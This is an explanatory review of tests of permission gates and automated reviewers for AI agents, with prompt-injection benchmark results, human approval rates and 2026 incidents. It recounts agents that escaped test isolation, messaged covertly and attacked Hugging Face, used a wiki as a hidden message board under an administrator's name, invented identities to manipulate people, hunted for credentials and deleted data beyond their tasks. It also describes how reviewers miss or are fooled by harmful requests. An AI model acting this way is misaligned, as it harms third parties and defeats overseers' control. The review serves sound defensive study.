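Researchers give an agent an ordinary task in a simulated environment, such as paying a bill. In some runs they plant a hostile instruction in something the agent will read, such as a line in the bill requesting a transfer to a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. They run the agent with and without the gate and count the harmful actions that went through and the legitimate tasks the agent completed. Some also measure how much delay the gate adds.

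Many studies use the same environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 cases. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, so 144 cases. In one of them, the user asks the agent to pay the December bill while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account.

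An ordinary program inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to check whether the attacker succeeded. Some earlier benchmarks used a language model as the judge, but a planted instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

The two counts need to be read together, because a gate that blocks everything stops every attack but also keeps the agent from completing any task. Attacks can also fail on an agent without a gate because the agent is too weak to carry them out. This is probably why Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to attack. In 2024, every model they tested completed less than 66% of the tasks when nobody was attacking it. Tests should therefore compare the same agent with and without the gate.

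### Assuming that the attack has fooled the model

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests the gate separately from the model's own resistance to attack. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the harmful call, simulating a model that an attacker has already manipulated, so only the gate can stop it. The gate keeps a record of the agent's actions in a session and blocks forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing an outsider. It also compares each action with a purpose that the user declared at the start.

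The test covered 609 pairs of tasks and attacks in AgentDojo. Without the gate, attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the setting and tool. With the gate, none succeeded. Destructive actions, such as deleting files, fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

Eighteen attacks got through. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same type as the actions the task needed, so a gate that checked only the type couldn't distinguish them. A purchasing gate that checked that an action was a payment but not who the payee was would have the same weakness. In the other four, no rule prohibited combining reading and deleting.

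Muruaga also ran the gate on two collections of prepared attacks, without a live agent. On InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, the gate blocked all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attacks that do harm directly. Most of these direct attacks need only one action, which the agent had permission to take. In Agent Security Bench (ASB), the gate stopped all 200 disruptive attacks and 140 of 200 stealthy ones. The other 60 used two kinds of export tool that were labelled in the set-up as writing data, although they sent it out. Muruaga rightly points out that the existing rules would have blocked these attacks if the tools had been labelled correctly, but operators also have to label tools and can make the same mistake.

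Separate runs with a stronger model and 949 pairs measured how much the gate reduced task completion. Without the gate, the agent completed the user's task in about 84% of the pairs. Completion fell by 13.9 points when the gate refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. When the gate refused them, completion fell most in the bank, from 68.8% to 50.0%. When the simulated person approved them, it fell most in the Slack workspace, from 73.0% to 60.0%. Completion in the bank then fell to 58.8%, and in the travel agency it did not fall.

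These figures probably overstate the gate's performance somewhat, because before the final runs Muruaga corrected software faults and rules that had proved unworkable in these same four settings. A firm writing its first set of rules for its own invoices would start without such corrections.

### Attacks on a live agent

In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested a gate without removing the model's own resistance to attacks. Under this gate, what an agent reads may inform it, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action. They tested it on AgentTrap, which has 91 malicious cases and 50 ordinary tasks, and on DTAP-150, which has 100 malicious and 50 ordinary tasks in fields such as finance and law.

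With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent's model, the rate of successful attacks on AgentTrap fell from 36.3% to 5.5%, and the task completion rate fell from 88% to 84%. On DTAP-150, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the attack success rate fell from 18% to 6%, but task completion fell further than on AgentTrap, from 94% to 76%, and a language model judge found clear over-blocking in 18% of the ordinary tasks. There were only 50 ordinary tasks, so the 76% score is compatible with a true rate between about 63% and 86%.

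A rival defence called ARGUS, which checks whether trustworthy evidence supports the agent's decisions, let through slightly fewer attacks in that test, 4% against 6%. But with ARGUS the agent completed only 52% of its ordinary tasks. For most operators, stopping two more attacks in a hundred would hardly be worth losing 24 more tasks in a hundred, although a hospital or a bank might decide otherwise.

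Qin and colleagues also used GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150 to compare enforcing the gate's policy in software with only stating it in the prompt. With the prompt alone, the attack success rate fell from 22% to 17%, and the agent still completed 86% of its tasks. With enforcement, the attack success rate fell to 4% and task completion fell to 75%. This is good evidence that most of the protection, and all of the drop in completed tasks, came from enforcement.

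At least one success on AgentTrap came from a poorly chosen block. In that case, planted material was meant to get the agent to publish a misleading ranking of suppliers. The gate blocked the agent from opening a list of vendors, then let it read seven other procurement files. The case counts as a success because the agent never produced the ranking, but an honest analyst would also have needed the list. Of the 17 failures with the two GPT models, 11 happened because the gate did not identify the decisive action as risky.

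*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) generates a new policy for each task. A language model reads the user's request and lists the tools and arguments the agent will need, and the gate blocks everything else. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. In the current version, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) determines whether a change would permit anything new. Changes that permit nothing new take effect automatically, and someone has to approve the rest.

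Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in AgentDojo, with GPT-4o in both roles, and from 70.3% to 3.9% in ASB. Shi and colleagues report that task completion stayed about the same. Most failures in ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

The 1.0% rate depended largely on the policy-writing model not proposing dangerous permissions, rather than on the solver, because the system in the main tests approved every proposed expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. With other models writing the policy, the rate was higher but still below 5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to read.

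### A contest and a speed test

Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers, with a prize of 5,000 dollars for beating the hardest of five levels. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed high amounts and any recipient, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. The gate had no decision to make in 202 of the 788 attempts, which Uchibeke attributes to the model declining to request a transfer. On the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

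The contest supports the claim that persuading the model isn't enough to get a forbidden action past the gate. It is much weaker evidence that a gate that allows legitimate work is safe. Uchibeke says the hardest level permitted no capabilities and had a limit of zero dollars, but elsewhere in the paper he says it allowed transfers to listed recipients within limits. If the limit was zero, the gate would also have refused every honest payment, and the 879 attempts mainly tested the software for faults. The contest didn't measure how the gate handled legitimate tasks. Players also chose their own level, so the two groups of attackers may have differed.

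Fatmi compared places to enforce a rule by argument, without running agents in each arrangement. An agent that calls its tools directly can skip authorisation. Instructions in the prompt may give different results for the same request. Checks inside individual tools don't cover the other tools, and a log of effects doesn't preserve the decision that allowed them. Fatmi concludes that nobody can restore these missing properties afterwards. He defines a good gate by the properties of his own design, so that design was bound to rank first. The test by Qin and colleagues is better evidence on the one comparison both make, between a prompt and an enforced rule.

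Fatmi tested his software with artificial requests on a single computer. It handled a million duplicate requests without executing any action twice, and it blocked every deliberate attempt to skip the check. But he also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, defining coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid grant. Taken literally, that means seven in 10,000 attempts executed without authorisation, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. He attributes the shortfall to malformed requests and deliberately injected faults.

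### Tests by outsiders

CaMeL, a 2025 design that shares its first author with AgentDojo, keeps the agent's plan separate from the data it reads and restricts where that data may go. A sentence planted in an invoice therefore shouldn't be able to add a payment to the plan.

*AgentDyn* (2026) tested existing defences in a new environment with shopping, software projects and daily errands. Some of its tasks require the agent to follow helpful instructions from third parties, much as an employee follows the payment instructions on a genuine invoice. Nearly all the defences that had scored almost perfectly on older benchmarks performed poorly there. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), no attack succeeded against CaMeL in this environment with any model, but the agent also completed no tasks, with or without an attack, so the result does not show that CaMeL can protect an agent while it does useful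 work.

The zeros do not prove that CaMeL's principle is wrong, because a lack of suitable policies may explain some of the failure. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests in this environment because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting. The tasks are also difficult for any gate that fixes its rules at the start. *AutoDojo* classifies only 18 of the 60 as fully specified. In 30, the user's request leaves details of the action open, and in 12 it leaves open the action itself.

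The closest thing to a replication of Progent is a test by Muruaga, who ran an earlier version with handwritten policies alongside his own gate. No attack succeeded against either. Progent completed 59.7% of the bank tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for Muruaga's gate. Muruaga had little reason to favor a rival, so the result is useful support for Progent. But the test did not cover the newer mechanism for approving expansions, and Muruaga did not publish the Progent run files.

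The table brings the results together. A dash means that the measure was not part of the test's main results.

| Test | Did the testers build the gate? | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Legitimate tasks completed | Median delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muruaga, AgentDojo | Yes | Data or money sent out: 75–100%, then 0%. Destruction: 38.6%, then 4.0%. Manipulation: 90.5%, then 12.1% | Down 8.6 points with simulated approvals, 13.9 without | 0.05 ms |
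| Muruaga, InjecAgent | Yes | 100%, then 29.2% | – | – |
| Muruaga, ASB | Yes | 100%, then 15.0% | – | – |
| Qin and colleagues, AgentTrap, four models | Yes | 13.2–63.7%, then 3.3–9.9% | 88–94%, then 84–94% | – |
| Qin and colleagues, DTAP-150, four models | Yes | 7–27%, then 1–6% | 86–94%, then 72–78% | – |
| Uchibeke, public contest | Yes | 74.6% under a loose policy, 0% under a strict one | – | 53 ms |
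| Fatmi, artificial requests | Yes | No agent in the test | – | 2.24 ms |
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | Yes | 39.9%, then 1.0% | About the same | – |
| Shi and colleagues, ASB | Yes | 70.3%, then 3.9% | About the same | – |
| Progent, run by Muruaga in AgentDojo | No, but he built a rival | 0% with the gate | 59.7% (bank), 88.5% (office) | – |
| CaMeL in *AgentDyn* | No | 0% with the gate | 0% | – |

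The table can't be used to rank the gates, because the attacks, models and tasks differ. The delays are not comparable either, because Muruaga and Fatmi timed a check on one machine, while Uchibeke timed an online service and excluded network time. Even so, the software would clearly add little delay for the firm. At 53 milliseconds each, checks on a thousand payments a month would take less than a minute in total. If one payment waits two hours for a finance officer, that wait is more than a hundred times as long. No test in the table includes this kind of wait, and Muruaga's simulated person approves at once.

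### Nine right blocks out of 109

Most of these tests contain far more attacks than a normal working month. In AgentTrap, 91 of 141 cases are malicious. Suppose instead that an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and that the gate catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

The gate then stops 9 harmful actions and misses one. It also stops 1% of the 9,990 legitimate actions, which is about 100. Someone who reviews the blocks therefore has about 109 to look at, and only 9 of them, or 8%, are right. In general, if a share h of all actions is harmful, the gate catches a share c of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the others, the proportion of right blocks is

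hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

With AgentTrap's mix of cases, and counting each case as one action, the same gate would make about 82 correct blocks and at most one false one. Reviewing the blocks would be easier in the test than at the firm, where it would be tedious.

At three minutes per block, reviewing the 109 blocks takes about five and a half hours. A reviewer who released all of them unread would be right 92% of the time but would let through every harmful action the gate had caught, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a reviewer. The firm could judge reviewers better by adding a few known harmful requests to the queue and counting how many they refuse.

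Improving the catch rate barely helps with the workload. A gate that caught all 10 harmful actions would still be right in only 9% of its blocks. If the original catch rate stayed the same but the gate wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate actions instead of 1%, there would be 19 blocks in all, and almost half would be right. False blocks may be fairly easy to reduce with fixed rules, because the same mistake tends to recur. If 60 of them concern one supplier missing from the list, adding it removes all 60.

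If a task takes ten actions and each independently has a 1% chance of being falsely blocked, about 10% of tasks will have at least one false block. On DTAP-150, Qin and colleagues found clear over-blocking in 6% to 18% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, so a 1% rate per action is not especially pessimistic.

### What the tests leave out

Real attackers adapt to defences. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack, and that a serious test needs attackers who know the defence and adjust to it. Muruaga wrote 24 attack variants with full knowledge of the gate. The gate blocked 23, and the other exploited the gate's lack of memory between sessions. But Muruaga also designed the gate, and people tend to miss the same weaknesses when they attack a system as when they designed it.

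The tasks are also short. AgentDojo's tasks need at most 18 tool calls, while a purchasing agent may run for months and deal with the same supplier hundreds of times. Harm that builds up over many sessions would hardly appear in these results.

There is a little evidence on groups of agents. Shi and colleagues put one gate around a coordinator and six specialised agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Muruaga checked 99 scripted chains in which agents passed tasks on two to eight times, and the gate decided correctly in all of them. In the first test, all the agents worked for the same user. This differs from a negotiation between a firm's agent and a supplier's agent, where each side has its own gate and its own view of a fair price.

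None of the tests includes an operator who would benefit from a weaker gate. The researchers wanted their gates to work and configured them accordingly, whereas a purchasing department with a backlog may want a higher limit. Two results suggest how much a weaker gate could matter. Successful data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9% when Muruaga removed a single rule from the gate, and the 74.6% success rate in Uchibeke's contest occurred with the gate on but its limits set high. Neither test measured how often operators would loosen a gate in practice.

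Finally, the scoring programs cover only what happens inside the simulation. If the agent writes a misleading sentence to a clerk, no simulated account changes, so the scoring misses it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for not addressing attacks on an agent's text, and Shi and colleagues accept that limit. The simulations can also exaggerate the danger. They count a transfer to an attacker's account as a loss as soon as the agent makes it, although a real bank might stop the transfer or recover the money.

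## What approvals and incidents in real use have shown

The simulated person in Muruaga's test approved every request, and real people refuse very few. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all the data on approvals comes from coding agents, and most of it from companies that measured their own products. Most of the evidence about failures comes from a few incidents in 2026, several of them during tests.

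### What users do with permission requests

In manual mode, Claude Code's software has a gate that requires the user's approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file. Most requests are routine, so if 99 in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 99% of them. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the requests. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send its requests to a second AI model instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model approves 99.1% of them.

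Measuring whether people pay attention to permission prompts requires planting a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

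Mistakes had few consequences for the testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study. An engineer working on her own firm's database would probably take more care. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic published the result to justify making automated approval the default, so it had an interest in a low figure. But even people who caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers would have missed more than half of them.

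University researchers with no product to sell found a milder version of the same pattern. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, where care matters most. These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the real share who have become less careful is higher.

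Some approval prompts don't tell even a careful user enough to make a sensible decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The purchasing firm would have the same problem if its finance officer received only a file name and a button.

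Many users eventually stop answering approval requests one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

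Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It bases this on the fact that they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This is plausible, though people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start. The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a harmful action isn't among the five main reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

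Human review of agents' finished work is also inconsistent. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written code changes that larger software projects accepted in May and June 2026. A human reviewer was on record for 55.7% of them. The share ranged from 87.5% for changes written by Cursor to 33.3% for those by Claude Code, but that ranking may not be reliable because the 230 changes were spread over several agents.

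### Ten hours of approvals a day

If agents take N actions a day, the gate sends a fraction g of them to a person, and each review takes m minutes, then reviewing takes N × g × m minutes a day. With 10,000 actions a day, 3% of them gated, and two minutes per review, there are 300 requests to review, which takes 600 minutes, or ten hours.

A bank could easily pay for this, since it is only a little more than one full-time job. Keeping the reviewer attentive is harder. She would reach her fiftieth request after an hour and 40 minutes, the point at which the paid testers were refusing about one dangerous command in 20. Someone who reviews for a living and takes breaks might do better, but she would still have 250 requests left. If she spent ten seconds on each request instead of two minutes, she would finish the day's work in 50 minutes but have little time to read beyond the title.

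The 3% assumption is not extreme. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions (7.2%) needed approval because they went beyond the agent's sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. At two minutes each, one person would need 24 hours to review them.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave the US Senate a similar warning on 30 September 2026. METR published his written statement as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports him saying that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. His point concerned detailed supervision,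 but a person would still have plenty of time to decide 20 or 30 important requests a day.

An operator can get down to that number by gating fewer actions, letting one approval cover many actions, or having software answer most requests.

### Gating fewer actions

Irreversible actions are the obvious candidates for a gate. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In a day of 10,000 actions, that would be 80 requests, or two hours and 40 minutes of work at two minutes each. The estimate is rough because a language model classified the actions from the calls themselves, and Anthropic could not tell, for instance, whether the financial trades in the sample were real or simulated.

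One objection to gating only irreversible actions is that a reversible step can lead to an irreversible one. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began looking for other credentials without asking. Reading a file containing credentials destroys nothing, so the gate would allow it, and the agent could then act with permissions that nobody had given it for the task.

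Shi and DiFranzo argue that checkpoints should come before consequential changes, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. But only 6 of the 63 documents they examined clearly described where the checkpoints were.

Sandboxes have a similar weakness. In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions ran without approval because they stayed inside the sandbox. This saves a lot of work, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox protects the operator only if someone has configured it correctly. If a live customer database is inside the sandbox by mistake, the agent can change the records without asking for approval.

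### One grant for many actions

If each signature covered ten similar actions on average, the 300 requests would fall to 30 and the ten hours to one. For example, the finance office might sign once for a month's payments to the paper supplier.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested rules of this kind on 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately, a second relied on a model's automatic review, and a third began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The standing rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But the group using them blocked 20 percentage points less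 of the overreach than the group that decided on each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points), and it did not reliably save time when the time spent setting the rules was counted.

This is weaker evidence against batch grants than it appears, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The study is therefore better evidence that people hesitate to commit in advance than that firm commitments fail. A finance office that has to name a payee and a maximum amount commits to much more than someone who clicks "ask".

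Overly broad rules are the more serious danger. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad because an interpreter will run whatever program the agent writes. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff. The finance officer's grant, which specified only "payment", was also too broad.

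### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer the option of having a model review an agent's actions in place of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing the reviewer without giving the agent new permissions. When Codex needs to act outside its sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow the action. If it refuses, it gives its reasons, and Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user.

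Anthropic's version, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it works roughly like this:

1. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check.
2. For most other actions, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking.
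3. If the quick answer is to block, the model examines the action again and reasons about it at length.
4. The agent receives a refusal with the reason and can try another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

The reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's requests. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the reviewing model to approve a request it should block, and removes the contents of files and web pages because attackers can plant instructions there.

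The second stage greatly reduces false blocks but lets more harmful actions through. On 10,000 real requests from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. The table lists these figures with the others that have appeared so far.

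| Reviewer | Test set | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach; 10,000 real requests | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | – |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | 7% | – |
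| OpenAI | Artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% | – |
| OpenAI | Artificial prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% | – |
| OpenAI | Real requests from staff | – | At most 0.9% |

The 17% is probably the most informative figure for an operator because it comes from real mistakes, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 0.7% is the least representative. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those cases too minor to matter.

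In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Better judgement would help, and so would tying permission to exact arguments, since a request to tidy something up doesn't specify a target or a limit.

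Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The test used 128 situations from software operations that were made ambiguous to produce errors, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary work. But many of the risky changes went through as file edits inside the project, which are never sent to the reviewing model. Improving the model wouldn't fix that, because the gate lacks complete mediation, meaning it doesn't check every action.

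People may still do worse. In the study with paid testers, the model refused 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and another model graded the harm.

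An automated reviewer greatly reduces the work for the person with ten hours of approvals. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way in 4 of these cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. At two minutes each, those 3 questions take the user six minutes a day. But nobody looks at the 713 approved requests unless someone later samples them from the log.

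The reviewer is itself a language model, and Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attacks had misled it into approving actions. They don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They add that the reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its aims, which could write a harmless-looking request or do the damage inside the sandbox. An operator can limit the risk by keeping fixed rules, such as the purchasing agent's 1,000-euro limit, in code.

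Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is hard to reconcile with the finding that testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless the requests are few and the reviewer knows the system well. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic has also argued against rules requiring approval of every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit commercially if regulators agreed. On the evidence so far, it is right to oppose requiring approval for every action, but that is not an argument against requiring it for a small number of irreversible ones.

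### Incidents in tests and other contained settings

Approval data covers cases where an agent stopped to ask a person for permission. In the best-known incidents of 2026, there was nobody for the agents to ask, because developers or evaluators were running them in environments they believed were closed.

The attack on Hugging Face in July began in an OpenAI test of agents' hacking skills. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that the agents escaped, found an unauthorised way to communicate and kept up the attack for several days. METR, which investigated with the research group Redwood, counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. In its August 2026 report, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying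 to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

Isolation failed. It put a boundary around the whole environment but no gate on each action. The boundary blocked the direct route to the internet and left at least one other route open. Exposed credentials then gave the agents access that a separate signing device or a gateway might have denied.

The records were detailed enough for METR to count messages and reconstruct motives weeks later, but they did not lead anyone at OpenAI to stop the attack in time. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, made it public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July, eight days after the attack had ended. A group has since sued OpenAI over the attack, as Liu (2026) notes in *Senate Hearing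 Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security evaluations dating back to April, according to an Anadolu Agency report that month. One model had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. The boundary existed, but someone had configured it wrongly, so targets that should have been simulated were real. If the first break-in happened in April, the public learned of it at least three months later. The agents' logs could have shown which addresses they contacted, but someone would have had to compare them with the list of intended targets during the tests.

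Disclosure seems to have taken at least as long in another OpenAI case. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. From 26 May, they made some edits under an administrator's name. The case became public in early September, more than three months later, and Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months. Containment had failed again. A wiki normally keeps an edit history, which is an independent record in Zhao's sense, but that history helps only if someone still maintains the site.

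Moody also reports an incident during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. The example of the purchasing agent that persuades the clerk to pay shows the same gap.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident within the 15 days that California's act normally allows for reporting a critical safety incident, while the cases involving the wiki and Anthropic's evaluations took far longer to become public. The comparison is only rough, because the act requires a report to the state, not to the affected organisation, and some of these cases may not count as critical. After three months, though, an affected organisation may already have deleted the logs it would need to find out what happened to its systems.

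In at least two of these incidents, the developers had told the agents to practise hacking, which no purchasing department would do, so the incidents overstate the danger of ordinary agents in that respect. They also understate it, because the environments belonged to organisations with unusually good security staff who expected trouble. An ordinary firm would probably have fewer records and take longer to notice a problem.

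### Incidents in ordinary use

The cases from everyday use are less dramatic and usually involve an agent that tried too hard to help. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" on her email, but no gate enforced that instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She noticed at once because she was watching, but someone who had left the agent running overnight would not have found out until morning.

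Anthropic says its internal incident log includes cases where agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access key to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. In one case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found several jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to a colleague.

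In another case, the agent's commands did pass through the gate. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers (small isolated units in which programs run) and had lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, according to Anthropic. The incident resembles the accident operators fear most, in which an agent wipes a live system in a few seconds. Prior review helped here where a stop button might not have. Auto mode also stopped an agent that had picked a role with full administrative control when asked to set up read-only access to billing data.

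In the test incidents, agents mostly escaped through a boundary that somebody believed was closed, whereas in ordinary use they mostly had permission to do what they did, but nothing checked the particular action. A firm that buys a purchasing agent is much more exposed to the second problem. A gate that checks the payee and the amount addresses it directly.

### What incident reports leave out

News reports rarely cover gates that work. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, an operator with 10,000 actions a day would have seven refusals a day, or more than 2,500 a year. Newspapers would report one deleted database but none of these refusals. A reader who knows only the published incidents could therefore conclude that gates usually fail, even if this operator's gate had failed only once in years.

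Counting refusals doesn't solve the problem, because a refusal may block a harmless action. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one refusal. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is effective, but the refusals could equally include many harmless commands, and Anthropic itself selected the three accidents it describes as prevented. The share of refusals that are wrong also depends on how rare harmful actions are. In the worked example of 10,000 actions, they were rare enough that most blocks were wrong.

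Incident reports also leave out failures that nobody noticed. An agent that copies a customer list does no visible damage, so it is less likely to be reported than one that deletes the list. Published cases therefore can't show how often gates fail or succeed.

An operator could produce much better evidence with little work. Each month, someone who doesn't run the agent could examine a random sample of refusals and another of approvals, decide which were right, and publish the results with the total number of actions. For the purchasing agent, reviewing 50 refusals and 50 approvals at two minutes each would take a little over three hours a month. Krishnan reports that Painter asked senators for something along these lines, urging companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work.

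## The record of alcohol interlocks in cars

Operators of AI agents would need years to collect samples of that kind, but road-safety researchers already have decades of data on a similar control, the alcohol interlock, including two randomised trials with more than 3,300 drivers. The interlock is also the fullest precedent for a gate with a reported log. The driver corresponds to the agent, the breath test to the gate's condition, and the court or licensing authority to the overseer. Drivers commit considerably fewer drink-driving offences while they are in an interlock programme, but most of the benefit fades after the device is removed, and many drivers never fit one.

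### From the breath test to the monthly visit

The driver blows into a mouthpiece beside the steering wheel. A sensor measures the alcohol in the breath, and a control unit lets current reach the starter only if the reading is below a set level. *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual level as between 0.02 and 0.04 grams per decilitre of blood, depending on the state. Most US states set the legal limit for ordinary drivers at 0.08.

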